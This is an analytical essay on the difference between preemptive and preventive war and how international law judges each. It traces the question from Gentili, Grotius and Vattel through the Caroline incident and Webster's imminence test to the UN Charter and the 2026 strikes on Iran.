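# Preemption, Prevention and the Test of Imminence

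## Two reasons to strike first and the law that judges them

Preemption and prevention are two reasons a state may attack before it is attacked. A state preempts when it strikes because it believes an adversary is about to attack, usually within days or weeks. It acts preventively when it expects no attack soon but strikes to stop a rival's power from growing. Political scientists use the distinction to explain why wars begin, while moral philosophers and lawyers use it to judge them. Most lawyers accept that a preemptive strike can count as self-defence but a preventive one cannot.

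A single rivalry can produce both preemption and prevention. Suppose A intercepts an order for the bombers of B, its neighbour and enemy, to take off at dawn, and B's ground crews are already fuelling them. If A bombs the runways at midnight, it acts preemptively. Suppose instead that B's bombers are in their hangars and nobody has ordered an attack, but B is building a weapons factory that will open in three years, and A expects to be the weaker side from then on. If A bombs the building site, it acts preventively. A might use the same aircraft and bombs in both cases.

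The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, separates preemption from prevention by motive. Preemptors do not want a war, but they expect an attack at any moment, feel they have no choice, and want the advantage of moving first. Preventers want a war soon, to block an adverse shift in relative military power and avoid risking a worse war later. A preventer need not fire the first shot. Levy, following the historian Fritz Fischer, gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame.

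In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007), the strategist Colin Gray focuses on how much choice the striker has. At midnight A can only strike the runways or take the blow and hit back. With three years to act, A can negotiate, apply economic pressure, try subversion, build up its own forces, or decide that it can live with B's factory. Gray therefore calls preventive war a "war of discretion". The table adds Gray's judgement on frequency, and the prevailing legal view, to Levy's comparison.

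| | Preemption | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the threat | An attack that the adversary has begun or is about to begin | Growth in the adversary's military power |
| Timing | Hours, days or weeks away | Months or years away, and it may never come |
| Motive | To gain the advantage of moving first | To fight before one's own relative power declines |
| How often it occurs | Rarely | Often, usually alongside other motives |
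| Legal standing | Lawful on the majority view, if the force is necessary and proportionate | Unlawful in the eyes of nearly all states and lawyers |

Preemption is rare because the definition is narrow: the enemy must be about to attack, and the defender must find out in time to act. Prevention looks common partly because of how people count it. Gray finds it hard to name a war in which prevention was not among the motives. That may be true, but it also means that the motive alone does not distinguish some wars from others. Levy finds preventive reasoning in many decisions for war but knows of no case in which it was enough by itself to cause one, so he prefers to treat prevention as a motive or a strategy rather than a type of war. He also reserves the term for military action. If a state that fears decline arms, finds allies or turns to covert action, Levy counts these as alternatives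 to preventive war.

Preemptors and preventers both judge that fighting now is better than fighting later. In the midnight case "later" means dawn, while in the factory case it means some year after the factory opens. The length of that gap changes what A can know. A can observe fuelled bombers and an intercepted order tonight. To judge the danger from the factory, A has to forecast what B will be able to build and what B's leaders will then want to do with it, and as Gray points out, intentions can change overnight. Gray has a separate category, precaution, for a strike against a danger that shows no real sign yet. If B had only begun to train engineers, and A bombed their college just in case, that would be precaution.

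Both labels depend on what the striker believed. If B's bombers were fuelling for an exercise and the intercepted order was part of a drill, A's raid was a terrible mistake, but it was still preemption because A acted to forestall an attack it thought was coming. If A's leaders bomb the factory and then announce, without believing it, that B was hours away from war, the raid is still preventive. Recent cases are hard to classify because leaders' announcements are public at once, while the evidence of what they believed is in cabinet minutes and intelligence files that historians may not see for decades.

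Gray, by contrast, reserves the term "preemption" for strikes against an attack that is under way or "very credibly imminent". At one point he asks for "incontrovertible evidence", which would exclude a strike based on an honest but flimsy belief. That definition seems too narrow, since it leaves hardly any room for mistaken preemption, which is one of the things people most need a word for. It is cleaner to define preemption by its motive and judge the evidence separately.

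In *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, a study of the attack that the United States and Israel launched on Iran on 28 February 2026, Federica D'Alessandra (2026) stresses that legality depends on both a government's justification and how well it fits the facts on the ground. A government that sincerely believes it is preempting an attack can therefore still break the law if its evidence is bad.

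### What the UN Charter permits

*Jus ad bellum* is the body of law and ethics that governs when a state may resort to force. Its central text is the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any other state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. The Security Council may authorise force to keep or restore the peace. Without that authorisation or the other state's consent, a state can lawfully fight on another's territory only under Article 51, which preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". (Collective self-defence means coming to the aid of another state under attack.) The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace, and a state that uses it must report to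 the Council immediately. Most states treat an armed attack as graver than a mere use of force.

Customary law, which comes from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, adds conditions that are not in the text of Article 51. Necessity means that peaceful ways of dealing with the attack, including diplomacy, are unavailable or exhausted, as Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) explains. Proportionality means that the defender uses no more force than it needs to counter the attack. Imminence means that the attack is about to happen, and it matters only when the attack has not yet occurred. Lawyers usually trace this condition to the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wanted the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming".

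A general sense of danger does not meet these conditions. International law does not permit states to use force in response to another state's hostile posture or in retaliation for past provocations, according to Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026). D'Alessandra accepts that Iran was a real and persistent threat to its neighbours but finds this insufficient, because the threat must be of an imminent armed attack.

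Marko Milanovic, a professor of public international law at the University of Reading, distinguishes three positions on how early self-defence may begin. He set them out when Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, in a post reported in Middle East Eye's *Israel's war on Iran is crime of aggression, not legal self-defence* (2025). He returned to them after the joint attack of 2026, in Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026).

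The strictest of the three allows force only after an attack has occurred. Its main support is the wording of Article 51, "if an armed attack occurs". On this reading, A may not strike the runways at midnight, however clear the intercepted order. Some states, especially in the Global South, take this view, as does the American law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell, who appears in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*. Its supporters can also cite the International Court of Justice, which tied self-defence to an actual armed attack in the Paramilitary Activities case between Nicaragua and the United States. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* describes this as a narrow reading of the right. The case is weaker support than it looks, because the judges expressly took no view on imminent attacks, which neither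 side had raised.

A more permissive position allows force against an attack that has not yet landed, but only if it is imminent. This position relies on the word "inherent" in Article 51. If states already had a right of self-defence before 1945, and that right covered imminent attacks, the drafters of the Charter left it in place. The United States and some other states hold that customary law includes such a right. On this view, A may bomb the runways only if nothing short of bombing would stop the attack, and it may not bomb the factory. Milanovic notes that some lawyers read imminence broadly, as the last window of opportunity to deflect an attack, but even on that reading the attacker must have both the intent and the capability to attack. B has no working factory yet, and A cannot show that B has decided on war.

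The most permissive position would allow A to bomb the factory as well, because a state could use force against a future threat, above all one that it thinks endangers its existence. Milanovic objects that this has no limit, since a state could act whenever it perceived such a threat, and little would remain of the prohibition in Article 2(4). Gray, who defends preventive war as an occasional option, thinks that preventive action is "legal, or legal enough", since the Charter does not oblige a victim to wait to be attacked. But he comes close to conceding Milanovic's point when he accepts that on his reading there is "no legal constraint on a state's right to resort to force". Most lawyers take that consequence as a reason to reject the reading.

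The middle position is the majority view, at least among lawyers who write on the subject. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, professor emeritus of military law at the University of Amsterdam, reports "broad agreement" that a state may act on clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future. AALEP's *Letter of Over 100 International Law Experts on Iran War* (2026) likewise accepts self-defence against an "actual or imminent armed attack". The balance among governments is harder to judge. Milanovic attributes the middle view to "some states" and the strict view to others, without counting them. The strict view is best described as a substantial minority position.

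The preventive view has much less support. Milanovic finds that virtually all states and legal experts reject it, and Gill counts only a "handful of States and experts" who would drop the requirement that the attack be near in time, chiefly where terrorism or weapons of mass destruction are involved. Commentators disagree about which states belong to this group. Kevin Jon Heller of the University of Copenhagen told Middle East Eye in 2025 that only Israel had endorsed preventive self-defence unequivocally and that the United States had done so occasionally. According to Just Security, the US government has never adopted the theory.

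### Why governments say "preemptive"

A government that has struck first benefits considerably from calling the strike "preemptive". The word presents the strike as falling within the position that most lawyers accept. It also shifts responsibility for the war to the other side, because in Gray's account a preemptor faces an enemy who has already decided to fight. If the government calls the same strike preventive, it admits that it could have waited and has to explain why it did not.

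Gray complained in 2007 that American officials had stretched "preemption" to cover every first use of force, including force against an enemy nowhere near ready to attack. He suspected that some of this was deliberate but thought most of it was innocent. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, lends some support to the innocent explanation by reporting that even specialists use a variety of poorly defined terms for self-defence in advance of an attack. "Anticipatory self-defence", for example, can mean any force that a state uses in claimed self-defence before the armed attack has landed, so it can cover both a strike on the runways and a strike on the factory.

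Israeli officials used both labels for the operation of June 2025. According to ICIR's *Are Israel’s actions in Iran illegal?*, the military announced a "preemptive, precise, combined offensive" against Iran's nuclear programme, while the ambassador to the UN spoke of a "preventative strike". The Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), warn against reading too much into the military's wording, because the announcement was not in legal language and did not mention self-defence or Article 51. They think "preemptive" may have described an escalation within a war that Israel and Iran were already fighting, which would need a different legal defence. But they agree with Milanovic that there is good reason to consider force against a non-imminent threat unlawful.

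The Israeli statements of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the term "preemptive". On 28 February Defence Minister Israel Katz announced a "preemptive" strike "to remove threats" (Mazumdaru, 2026, *Israel says launched 'preemptive' strike against Iran*). Katz also warned of a missile and drone attack on Israel, but as a result of the Israeli strike (Michigan Public, 2026). Four days later he told military intelligence officials that Israel had planned the operation for the middle of the year, with the same set of targets. According to Dawn's *Israel initially planned to strike Iran in mid-2026* (2026), Israel moved the date forward because of events inside Iran, the position of the US president and the chance of a combined operation. The reasons Katz gave did not include an Iranian decision to attack. By this account, Israel chose when to strike, which Gray's preemptor cannot do.

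On the first day, President Trump spoke of "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime". The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published the American legal case on 21 April, available as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He based the case on an "ongoing international armed conflict" with Iran and, as Just Security's analysis points out, did not rely on any imminent Iranian attack.

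## Early modern arguments about attacking a growing neighbour

The argument over whether A may bomb B's unfinished factory is more than two centuries older than Webster's test of imminence. Early modern jurists asked whether a ruler who fears what a neighbour will do with its growing power may go to war before the neighbour has wronged anyone. Alberico Gentili, Hugo Grotius and Emer de Vattel answered this question between 1598 and 1758, and they disagreed mainly over how much the ruler must know about the neighbour's intentions. They appealed to the practice of nations and to natural law, the principles that they thought reason could show to bind every ruler.

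Early modern writers inherited a strict doctrine. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian and the leading figure of the school of Salamanca, taught that the only just cause of war is a harm already inflicted. Panizza (2005) explains in *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili’s De Iure Belli* that this left two rights. Anyone, prince or private person, could repel an immediate attack, and a legitimate ruler could also go to war afterwards to punish the wrong. Neither right allowed an attack on a neighbour who had merely become strong.

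### Gentili and Bacon on just fear

Gentili thought this far too restrictive. He was an Italian Protestant who had fled the Inquisition and became Regius Professor of Civil Law at Oxford in 1587. According to Classics of Strategy's *Alberico Gentili, De Jure Belli Libri Tres*, he wrote his treatise on the law of war during the English debates that the Spanish Armada provoked. The fuller edition appeared in 1598. In Book I he accepts the ordinary right to repel force with force, which he calls necessary defence, and in chapter 14 he adds "expedient" defence, which applies "when we make war through fear that we may ourselves be attacked". The danger need not be close. Gentili allows a state to anticipate dangers that an enemy has "meditated and prepared", and also those that nobody has yet meditated but that are "probable and possible".

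He first argues that waiting is dangerous. A state, he says, should not wait for violence "if it is safer to meet it halfway", or have to suffer an injury before it may avenge one.

Some Roman jurists had held that fear justifies an act only if the danger is actual and evident. Gentili replies that private-law definitions do not suit a public question of this importance. He quotes Cicero's remark that every man should have "the privilege of fearing what he chooses", and a maxim from the *Digest*, the Roman law compilation, that nobody may dictate to another what he is to fear. These quotations are hard to reconcile with his definition of "just fear" as a fear that even a very courageous man might properly feel. That definition assumes that an outsider can tell a reasonable fear from a foolish one, while Cicero's remark leaves the judgment to whoever is afraid.

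Gentili seems to have recognised the difficulty. He concedes that he can give no general rule for when fear justifies war, and relies instead on the maxim of statecraft that "we should oppose powerful and ambitious chiefs", because they are never satisfied and end by attacking everyone. His examples are the Turks and the Spaniards, both of whom he accuses of scheming to rule the world. "Shall we wait until actually they take up arms?" he asks. He also praises Lorenzo de' Medici for keeping Italy at peace by making sure that no state could dominate the rest, and warns that Europe will fall unless something can resist Spain. But Lorenzo's example supports balancing a strong power much better than it supports attacking one.

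Panizza points out that Gentili says nothing here about Islam or the Counter-Reformation and argues only from the logic of power. His surroundings still matter. He was writing for a country that Spain had just tried to invade, and historians of international law, as Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* describes, have become wary of reading such thinkers as timeless authorities. (From 1605 Gentili worked in London as counsel for the King of Spain.)

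The main weakness of expedient defence is that both sides can use it at once, so it does little to restrain either. If A may attack because it fears B, then B, once it learns how frightened A is, has good reason to fear A and may attack first. Gentili could accept this because he believed that people see justice only dimly, and that in most wars it is better to assume that both sides have a plausible claim.

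The English statesman Francis Bacon listed three just grounds for war with Spain in *Advice to Buckingham*, a manuscript of about 1624 that was printed in 1629 as *Considerations touching a warre with Spaine*. One was a "just fear" of subversion, which he considered a lawful cause of war in itself, even if Spain had not yet attacked.

### Grotius's demand for certainty

A year later the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius published *De iure belli ac pacis* (On the Law of War and Peace). He rejected Gentili's position outright and cited him in the margin.

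Grotius begins with individuals, in the chapter *Defense of Person and Property*. A person may kill an attacker only if the danger is *praesente et certo, non opinabili* (present and certain, not a matter of opinion), according to the Latin heading in DBNL's *De iure belli ac pacis*. If a man seizes a weapon and clearly means to kill me, I may strike first, because in moral matters as in nature "there is no point without some breadth". Fear of what someone might be intending is not enough. Grotius quotes Livy's observation that men who guard against their own fears make themselves terrifying to others, which is also the problem with Gentili's rule.

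In Grotius's hardest example, I discover that someone plans to poison me or destroy me with false witnesses, but intends no immediate violence. Grotius says I may not kill him, even though his intention is plain, because I can probably prevent the plot or take it to the authorities. So an individual who is certain of another's intent still may not kill him if there is time to do something else. In the case of A and B, the intercepted order for a dawn raid resembles the seized weapon, while a secret plan to attack in three years, when the factory is running, is closer to the poison.

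Grotius recognises the obvious objection that states have no magistrate to turn to, since he says that public war begins where judicial remedies end. He therefore gives sovereigns the additional right to punish wrongs as well as repel them, and so to act against a remote aggression. How far this right extends depends on the translation. The abridged English version says that suspicion of hostile intentions will "authorise indirect hostility", which seems to permit almost anything short of open war. The fuller translation that Panizza quotes is much narrower. It allows a sovereign to forestall distant violence indirectly, "by inflicting punishment for a wrong action commenced but not carried out", so the neighbour must already have begun to do wrong.

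Grotius says that a neighbour's growth is not a wrong. He admits that rulers consider a neighbour's rising power when they decide on war, and that if they already have a just cause, it may be shrewd to act on it before the neighbour gets stronger. But he holds that expediency cannot supply the just cause. He writes that it is "abhorrent to every principle of equity" to claim that the mere possibility of being attacked gives a right to attack. Human life never offers complete security, he argues, and a ruler should meet uncertain fears with trust in divine providence and precautions that harm no one.

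Later in Book II, in the chapter *On the Unjust Causes of War*, Grotius says a ruler may attack a growing neighbour if he is sure that the neighbour has both the power and the intention to attack. Defensive war requires necessity, and there is no necessity without that certainty. Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war* gives the standard as "moral Certainty" of sufficient forces and of "a full Intention". Moral certainty, which the Latin describes as the kind of certainty that moral questions admit, is less than mathematical proof but much more than probability.

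Grotius considers a neighbour who builds fortifications near the border that no treaty forbids but that might one day be used for an attack. He denies that this justifies war, since the worried ruler can build fortifications of his own. Michael Walzer takes a similar view in *Just and Unjust Wars*, where he says that ordinary arms-race preparations do not count as a threat unless they break an agreed limit.

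It is not entirely clear how the two chapters fit together. Chapter 1 requires a present danger, while chapter 22 requires certainty about power and intent and does not mention time. If A had reliable minutes of a meeting at which B's cabinet resolved to attack in three years, chapter 22 on its own might allow A to act now. Panizza thinks that the requirement of certain intent reduces the case to ordinary self-defence, and the poison example supports this reading. On either reading, A cannot bomb the factory merely because B will be stronger once it opens.

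This has made Grotius useful to opponents of preventive war. Clough and Stiltner name him among the just war thinkers who refused to accept fear of an enemy's intentions as a ground for attack, a position that was challenged in the debates over Iraq and Iran. His advice is also hard on weak states, because a ruler who cannot match his neighbour's fortifications has little to rely on except providence, while one who can match them loses only money.

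### Vattel on power joined to will

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel tried to keep Grotius's principle without accepting that consequence. In *Of War*, the third book of *The Law of Nations* (1758), he calls whether a state may attack a growing neighbour a "very celebrated question" and presents the strongest argument for each side. One side argues that a state that grows through good government, inheritance or free election wrongs nobody. The other argues that experience shows dominant powers rarely fail to oppress their neighbours once they can do so with impunity, and that a state that waits for the oppression to begin may have lost the means to resist.

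Vattel begins by agreeing with Grotius that war is lawful only to avenge an injury or to prevent one that threatens, and that an increase of power "cannot, alone and of itself," give anyone a right to take up arms. He answers the objection that the safety of the people overrides such rules by arguing that certain means are unlawful because their general use would be disastrous for all nations. A state that attacks growing neighbours for its own safety helps establish a practice that makes every state less safe.

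Vattel adds that power threatens an injury only when the will to injure accompanies it. He begins to depart from Grotius by arguing that where a state can oppress with impunity, one can "almost always" suppose that it wants to. This presumption does not prove the will in any particular case, but it entitles the neighbours to take "the first appearances" as sufficient. By this he means a record of injustice, rapacity, pride, ambition or "an imperious thirst of rule". When a state with such a record is about to gain a formidable addition to its power, its neighbours may demand securities, meaning guarantees of its good conduct. If it hesitates to give them, they may stop it by force.

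Vattel then explains why appearances can be enough. People have to act on probabilities, and the strength of their right to ward off a danger is a "compound ratio" of how likely the evil is and how great it would be. In other words, the strength of the right varies with *p* × *H*, where *p* is the probability of the injury and *H* is its magnitude, so the greater the feared harm, the lower the probability a state needs before it may act. Vattel gives no threshold, but if, for example, one harm justified force at a probability of 60 per cent, a harm three times as great would justify it at 20 per cent. He says that for a slight loss a state should wait until it is certain of the threat, but that when its survival is at stake "our precaution and foresight cannot be extended too far".

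Taken alone, that last remark would undermine his first step. Any great power has some small chance of destroying its neighbour, and if the harm is large enough, even a small chance would justify an attack. The argument holds because Vattel treats signs of ill will as a separate condition, so high stakes alone do not make a powerful state with a clean record a lawful target. But he also says that states with the power to oppress nearly always have the will to do so, and a frightened government will therefore find this condition easy to meet.

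Vattel supports the argument with the example of a stranger in a forest who levels a musket at me. I cannot be certain that he means to fire, but nobody would expect me to wait and see. The example is persuasive, but it is a case of preemption. The musket is already pointed at me and he may fire within a second, so even Grotius would let me act. Vattel needs the example to cover a prince who is "on the point of rising to an enormous power" and may not attack for years. His deadline for acting is the moment the prince acquires that power, after which it may be too late to resist him. The example gives no reason to treat that deadline like the moment of attack.

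Vattel handles military preparations in the same way. If a neighbour builds border fortresses, equips a fleet and assembles an army in peacetime, a state should first ask why. If it has good reason to doubt the answer, it may demand securities, and a refusal is "ample indication of sinister designs" and justifies striking first. If the neighbour has never shown bad faith and the two have no quarrel, the state should accept his word and take sensible precautions. This gives diplomacy a practical purpose, because the demand for securities can produce new evidence. That evidence can also mislead, because Vattel counts a refusal as a sign of guilt even though a government may refuse out of fear of the state making the demand, or because giving guarantees would leave it exposed.

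For a rising power that gives no cause for complaint, Vattel recommends alliances among the weaker states and trade preferences that exclude it. These measures are always lawful. He doubts that states will often need to rely on them alone, because he thinks it "perhaps wholly unprecedented" for a state to grow remarkably without giving others a just grievance. Once a rising power commits even a small injustice against anyone, all the others may join the victim and weaken the offender. He says the rulers of Europe should have used the emperor Charles V's seizure of Milan as an occasion to help France and reduce his power.

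### The Spanish succession

Vattel's main example is the Spanish succession. Charles II of Spain died without children in 1700 and left his empire to Philip, Duke of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. A coalition that included England, the Dutch Republic and the Austrian Habsburgs fought France and Spain over the inheritance from 1701 to 1714. Vattel defends an imaginary war, which is easy to mistake for this one.

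Vattel asks the reader to suppose that Charles II had left Spain to Louis XIV himself, joining France and Spain in one monarchy. He accepts that two nations have a right to unite if they mean no harm to others. But France and Spain could each govern and defend itself alone, so outsiders could reasonably presume that the purpose of the union was to dominate them. Louis's repeated displays of ambition were strong evidence of his will to do so. The union would also have increased his power enormously, and the feared result was the "servitude" of Europe. The other states could therefore have joined to stop the union without waiting for Louis to consolidate it.

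In fact, the heir was a younger prince, the Spanish nation had invited him, and the two crowns stayed separate. Vattel writes that the powers of Europe had learned to dread Louis so much that they would not let any prince of his house rule Spain. Philip kept the throne despite their opposition, and Vattel adds that "it has since appeared that their policy was too suspicious". Louis was equally ambitious in both cases, but the actual bequest added much less to his power, so the case for war was weaker.

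Vattel's verdict that the war was unnecessary relies on hindsight. He was writing more than forty years after the peace, while the coalition had to decide without knowing how Philip would behave. The war may also have helped produce the harmless result on which Vattel bases his verdict. In the peace settlement, Philip renounced his claim to the French throne, which is much the sort of security that Vattel would have had the powers demand at the start. His own procedure suggests a better way to criticise the coalition, by asking whether it could have obtained that renunciation without a war.

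### What evidence of will must accompany power

Suppose A's ministers show the plans of B's factory to each of the three jurists and ask what else A needs before it may bomb the factory.

Gentili would require little evidence beyond B's reputation. He describes the Turks and Spaniards as ambitious and says they were plotting, but he does not require proof of a plot, and at one point he writes that "it is enough to be able to do harm". Grotius would require the ministers to have evidence that left no reasonable doubt that B intended to attack. Even then, he would probably reject an attack on B if they had three years to try something else. Vattel would ask how B has treated its neighbours, how much stronger the factory will make it, and how it responded when A asked for guarantees.

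The evidence Vattel requires is far easier to collect than the evidence Grotius requires, because past aggression is public and plans for an attack are secret. Vattel himself says that almost every rising power has committed some aggression. But past conduct is also weaker evidence, since it doesn't show what B intends to do with this factory. The three rules also differ in how B can keep itself safe. Under Grotius's rule, B is safe as long as it does not set out to attack anyone. Under Vattel's, a B with a bad record can still protect itself by offering guarantees that A has reason to believe. Under Gentili's, B's only reliable protection is to stop growing.

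## The Caroline incident and the test of imminence

Early jurists argued over evidence of intent. Modern lawyers also ask how urgent the danger is, and the test they usually quote comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over a steamboat called the Caroline.

### The raid on the Niagara River

In 1837 a militia put down a rebellion against British rule in Upper Canada, now southern Ontario. The leaders escaped to New York State and appealed publicly for weapons and volunteers, and in mid-December their followers occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River. According to documents in *The Webster-Ashburton Treaty*, an American marshal found 200 or 300 armed men there, mostly from the American side, and reported that the camp had grown to about 1,000. American officials had issued warrants but could not serve them. The rebels fired cannon at the people living on the Canadian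 bank, about 600 yards away. Navy Island was Canadian, and *The case of Alexander McLeod* points out that Britain's claim to self-defence would have been much weaker if any of the island had been American.

The rebel leader William Lyon Mackenzie had chartered the Caroline, a 71-foot American steamer, to bring supplies to the island, according to Brock University Library's *The Caroline Affair*. On 29 December it made several trips and then tied up for the night at Schlosser, on the American bank. Around midnight Commander Andrew Drew of the Royal Navy arrived with 45 men in five boats. They drove off the 33 people on board, set the steamer on fire and sent it drifting towards Niagara Falls. A musket ball killed an American, Amos Durfee, on the dock. Early newspaper reports greatly exaggerated the number of deaths. Later accounts often add the death of a cabin boy known as "Little Billy",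 but the legal scholar James Green doubts it in *Docking the Caroline* because the crew did not mention it in their testimony.

The United States demanded redress. Britain replied that it had acted in self-defence and that the Americans were not enforcing their own laws along the frontier. The dispute was easing when, in November 1840, New York authorities arrested Alexander McLeod, a British Canadian who had apparently boasted while drunk of taking part in the raid. They charged him with murder. Britain demanded his release, arguing that the raid was an official act for which no individual could be liable. Daniel Webster, who became Secretary of State in 1841, accepted that principle, but a New York court refused to free McLeod, and he stayed in custody until a jury acquitted him on an alibi. By then the two governments were again arguing about whether the raid itself had been lawful.

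### What Webster's formula excludes

On 24 April 1841 Webster wrote to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He sent an extract from this letter in July 1842 to Lord Ashburton, who had come to Washington to settle the Canadian boundary. Webster placed the burden of proof on the state that had used force. He explained that the burden was so heavy because Britain had committed hostile acts in the territory of "a power at peace", which only a "clear and absolute necessity" could justify.

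"Instant" means that the need to use force exists now. This excludes A's raid on the factory, since nothing B is building can hurt A within the next three years. Webster applied the word strictly, requiring Britain to show that "daylight could not be waited for". Britain's case could therefore fail if it could have waited even a few hours.

"Overwhelming" describes how strong the need must be. Webster does not define it, but elsewhere in the letter he asks for a necessity that is "present and inevitable". A state fails this part of the test if it strikes because the moment is favourable, or in response to a danger that is serious but bearable.

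"No choice of means" excludes force when something milder would work. Webster wanted proof that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, and that seizing and holding the vessel would not have been enough. He also described at length the American laws against private military expeditions and the punishments courts had imposed under them. This supported his case because Britain did not need to send Drew if it could rely on American law enforcement. Ashburton replied that Britain had protested without effect. He cited an American government attorney's report that a militia regiment on a neighbouring American island had stood by while men fired on Canada from there.

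"No moment for deliberation" is hard to take literally. Suppose that one evening A intercepts B's order to attack. A's ministers meet, choose targets and brief the crews, and A bombs B's runways at midnight. If this counts as deliberation, A fails the test, even though this is a very clear case of preemption. A more sensible reading is that A has no time to try anything else first, though the phrase then adds little to "no choice of means".

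Ashburton nevertheless answered the phrase literally. He said that Drew had expected to find the Caroline at Navy Island, on British ground. Drew saw that the ship lay on the American side only when he rounded the island in the dark, and he had to decide on the spot. This shows that Drew improvised the violation of American territory, but not that Britain had no time to deliberate about the expedition, which it had planned.

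Webster also set a condition on how Britain used force. Even if necessity allowed the raiders to enter the United States, they must have done "nothing unreasonable or excessive", because necessity limits the act it justifies. Lawyers now call this condition proportionality. Webster objected that the raiders had attacked sleeping, unarmed men in the dark, had not tried to separate the guilty from the innocent, and had sent the steamer over the falls without caring who might still be on board. Ashburton answered that Drew chose the night to reduce loss of life, that the current was too strong to tow the vessel away, and that he had it drawn into the stream to protect the people of Schlosser from the fire. Proportionality means that a real emergency on B's runways would not entitle A to burn B's capital.

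Ashburton accepted the standard. He wrote that the two governments were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles of international law", repeated Webster's formula, and argued that the facts met it as fully as any in history. He asked how long you must wait for the proper authority to rescue you if a man is striking you with a long weapon from ground you may not enter. He also regretted that Britain had not immediately explained itself and apologised. On 6 August Webster replied that President Tyler would let the matter drop, though neither side had changed its mind about whether the raid was necessary.

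### From a letter to a legal standard

For decades states had little use for the formula. A nineteenth-century state could lawfully go to war, so it seldom needed a legal excuse for using lesser force. The Canadian law professor Craig Forcese, in *Banning War*, describes how the Caroline began as one example of a broad idea of self-preservation and became the defining example of self-defence in the early twentieth century. This happened as states began to outlaw war, most famously in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which made the exceptions much more important. In 1938 the British lawyer Robert Jennings wrote that the Caroline case had turned self-defence from a "political excuse" into a legal doctrine. On Forcese's account, this change came much closer to 1938 than to 1842.

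The most important court to use the formula was the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried the leaders of Nazi Germany after the Second World War. Germany had invaded neutral Norway on 9 April 1940. The defendants argued that it had been forced to act before the Allies occupied the country, and their argument led to what *Remembering the Caroline* describes as the first thorough post-war treatment of self-defence. The judges held that preventive action in foreign territory required "an instant and overwhelming necessity for self-defense", a slight rewording of Webster. (They used "preventive" for any force that comes before an attack.)

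The tribunal then looked at why Germany had invaded. In October 1939 Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, had written a memorandum, "Gaining of Bases in Norway". He gave the aim as improving Germany's strategic position and did not mention forestalling the Allies. On 13 March 1940 General Alfred Jodl noted in his diary that Hitler was "still looking for an excuse". Ten days later the naval staff recorded that it did not expect a large British move into Norwegian waters at that time.

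Some evidence supported Germany's defence. In January the chief of the naval staff had been firmly convinced that Britain meant to occupy Norway soon. An Allied operation was also close when Germany invaded on 9 April. The Allies planned to take Norwegian harbours and airfields, and had postponed a convoy's sailing from 5 April to 8 April. The tribunal still rejected the defence, because Germany had made its plans long before and for other reasons. It found that the planners wanted, at most, to prevent an Allied occupation "at some future date". The tribunal could distinguish preemption from prevention by motive because it had the captured diaries.

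The defendants also argued that Germany alone could decide whether it needed to act. Many states had reserved that judgment to themselves when they signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact. The tribunal answered that a claim of self-defence "must ultimately be subject to investigation and adjudication" if international law was ever to be enforced. This ruling was arguably more important than the one on urgency. The invasion of Norway would have failed almost any test of self-defence, so the case is of little help in predicting how a court would apply Webster's words to a state that honestly feared an attack.

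### How much authority the formula has

By the late twentieth century, lawyers commonly treated Webster's letter as stating the general rule. Kearley questions this in *Raising the Caroline* and, as Green reports, thinks the formula is relevant only to certain kinds of self-defence. Green also lists the broader objections that one incident cannot create customary law and that the two governments may have agreed for political rather than legal reasons.

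Ashburton's private letters lend the second objection some support. He told London that unless he settled the Caroline affair, there would be "a general indisposition to settle any thing else", so he had a strong motive to sound agreeable. But he also wrote that he had said no more than he thought was due. His public note is more damaging to the formula. After agreeing with Webster on principle, he added that it was "neither easy nor safe" to define the limits of a plea of necessity, and that one should look mainly to the parties' intentions. He accepted a narrow exception for self-defence, but he does not seem to have adopted a precise test.

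The Caroline is also an odd source for a rule about attacks that have not happened yet. The rebels had held Navy Island for nearly two weeks, and their guns were already firing. Webster and Ashburton were arguing about whether Britain could pursue a private armed band into a country that had not attacked it. Webster demanded such strong justification because the United States was at peace with Britain. If state B has ordered its bombers to take off at dawn, it has less right than the United States had to complain when state A strikes first, and perhaps A should have to prove less than Britain did. But B, too, is at peace until it attacks, and A may have misunderstood the order.

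Some critics add that the Caroline formula predates the general ban on force. In 1842 Britain was free to declare war on the United States, so the formula limited only what a state could do short of war. The UN Charter removed that freedom, and a critic can conclude that a rule from the old system is a poor guide to the new one. But it would be strange if the exception for self-defence had grown wider when states made the prohibition stricter.

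The main practical objection is that hardly anyone could pass the test. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* cites the political scientist Michael Doyle, who finds virtually no use of force in history that meets it. Several scholars regard Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in 1967 as the classic case of lawful anticipation. Egypt had massed forces on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, but Israel's ministers had time to debate what to do. Some governments and lawyers have responded by loosening the imminence requirement.

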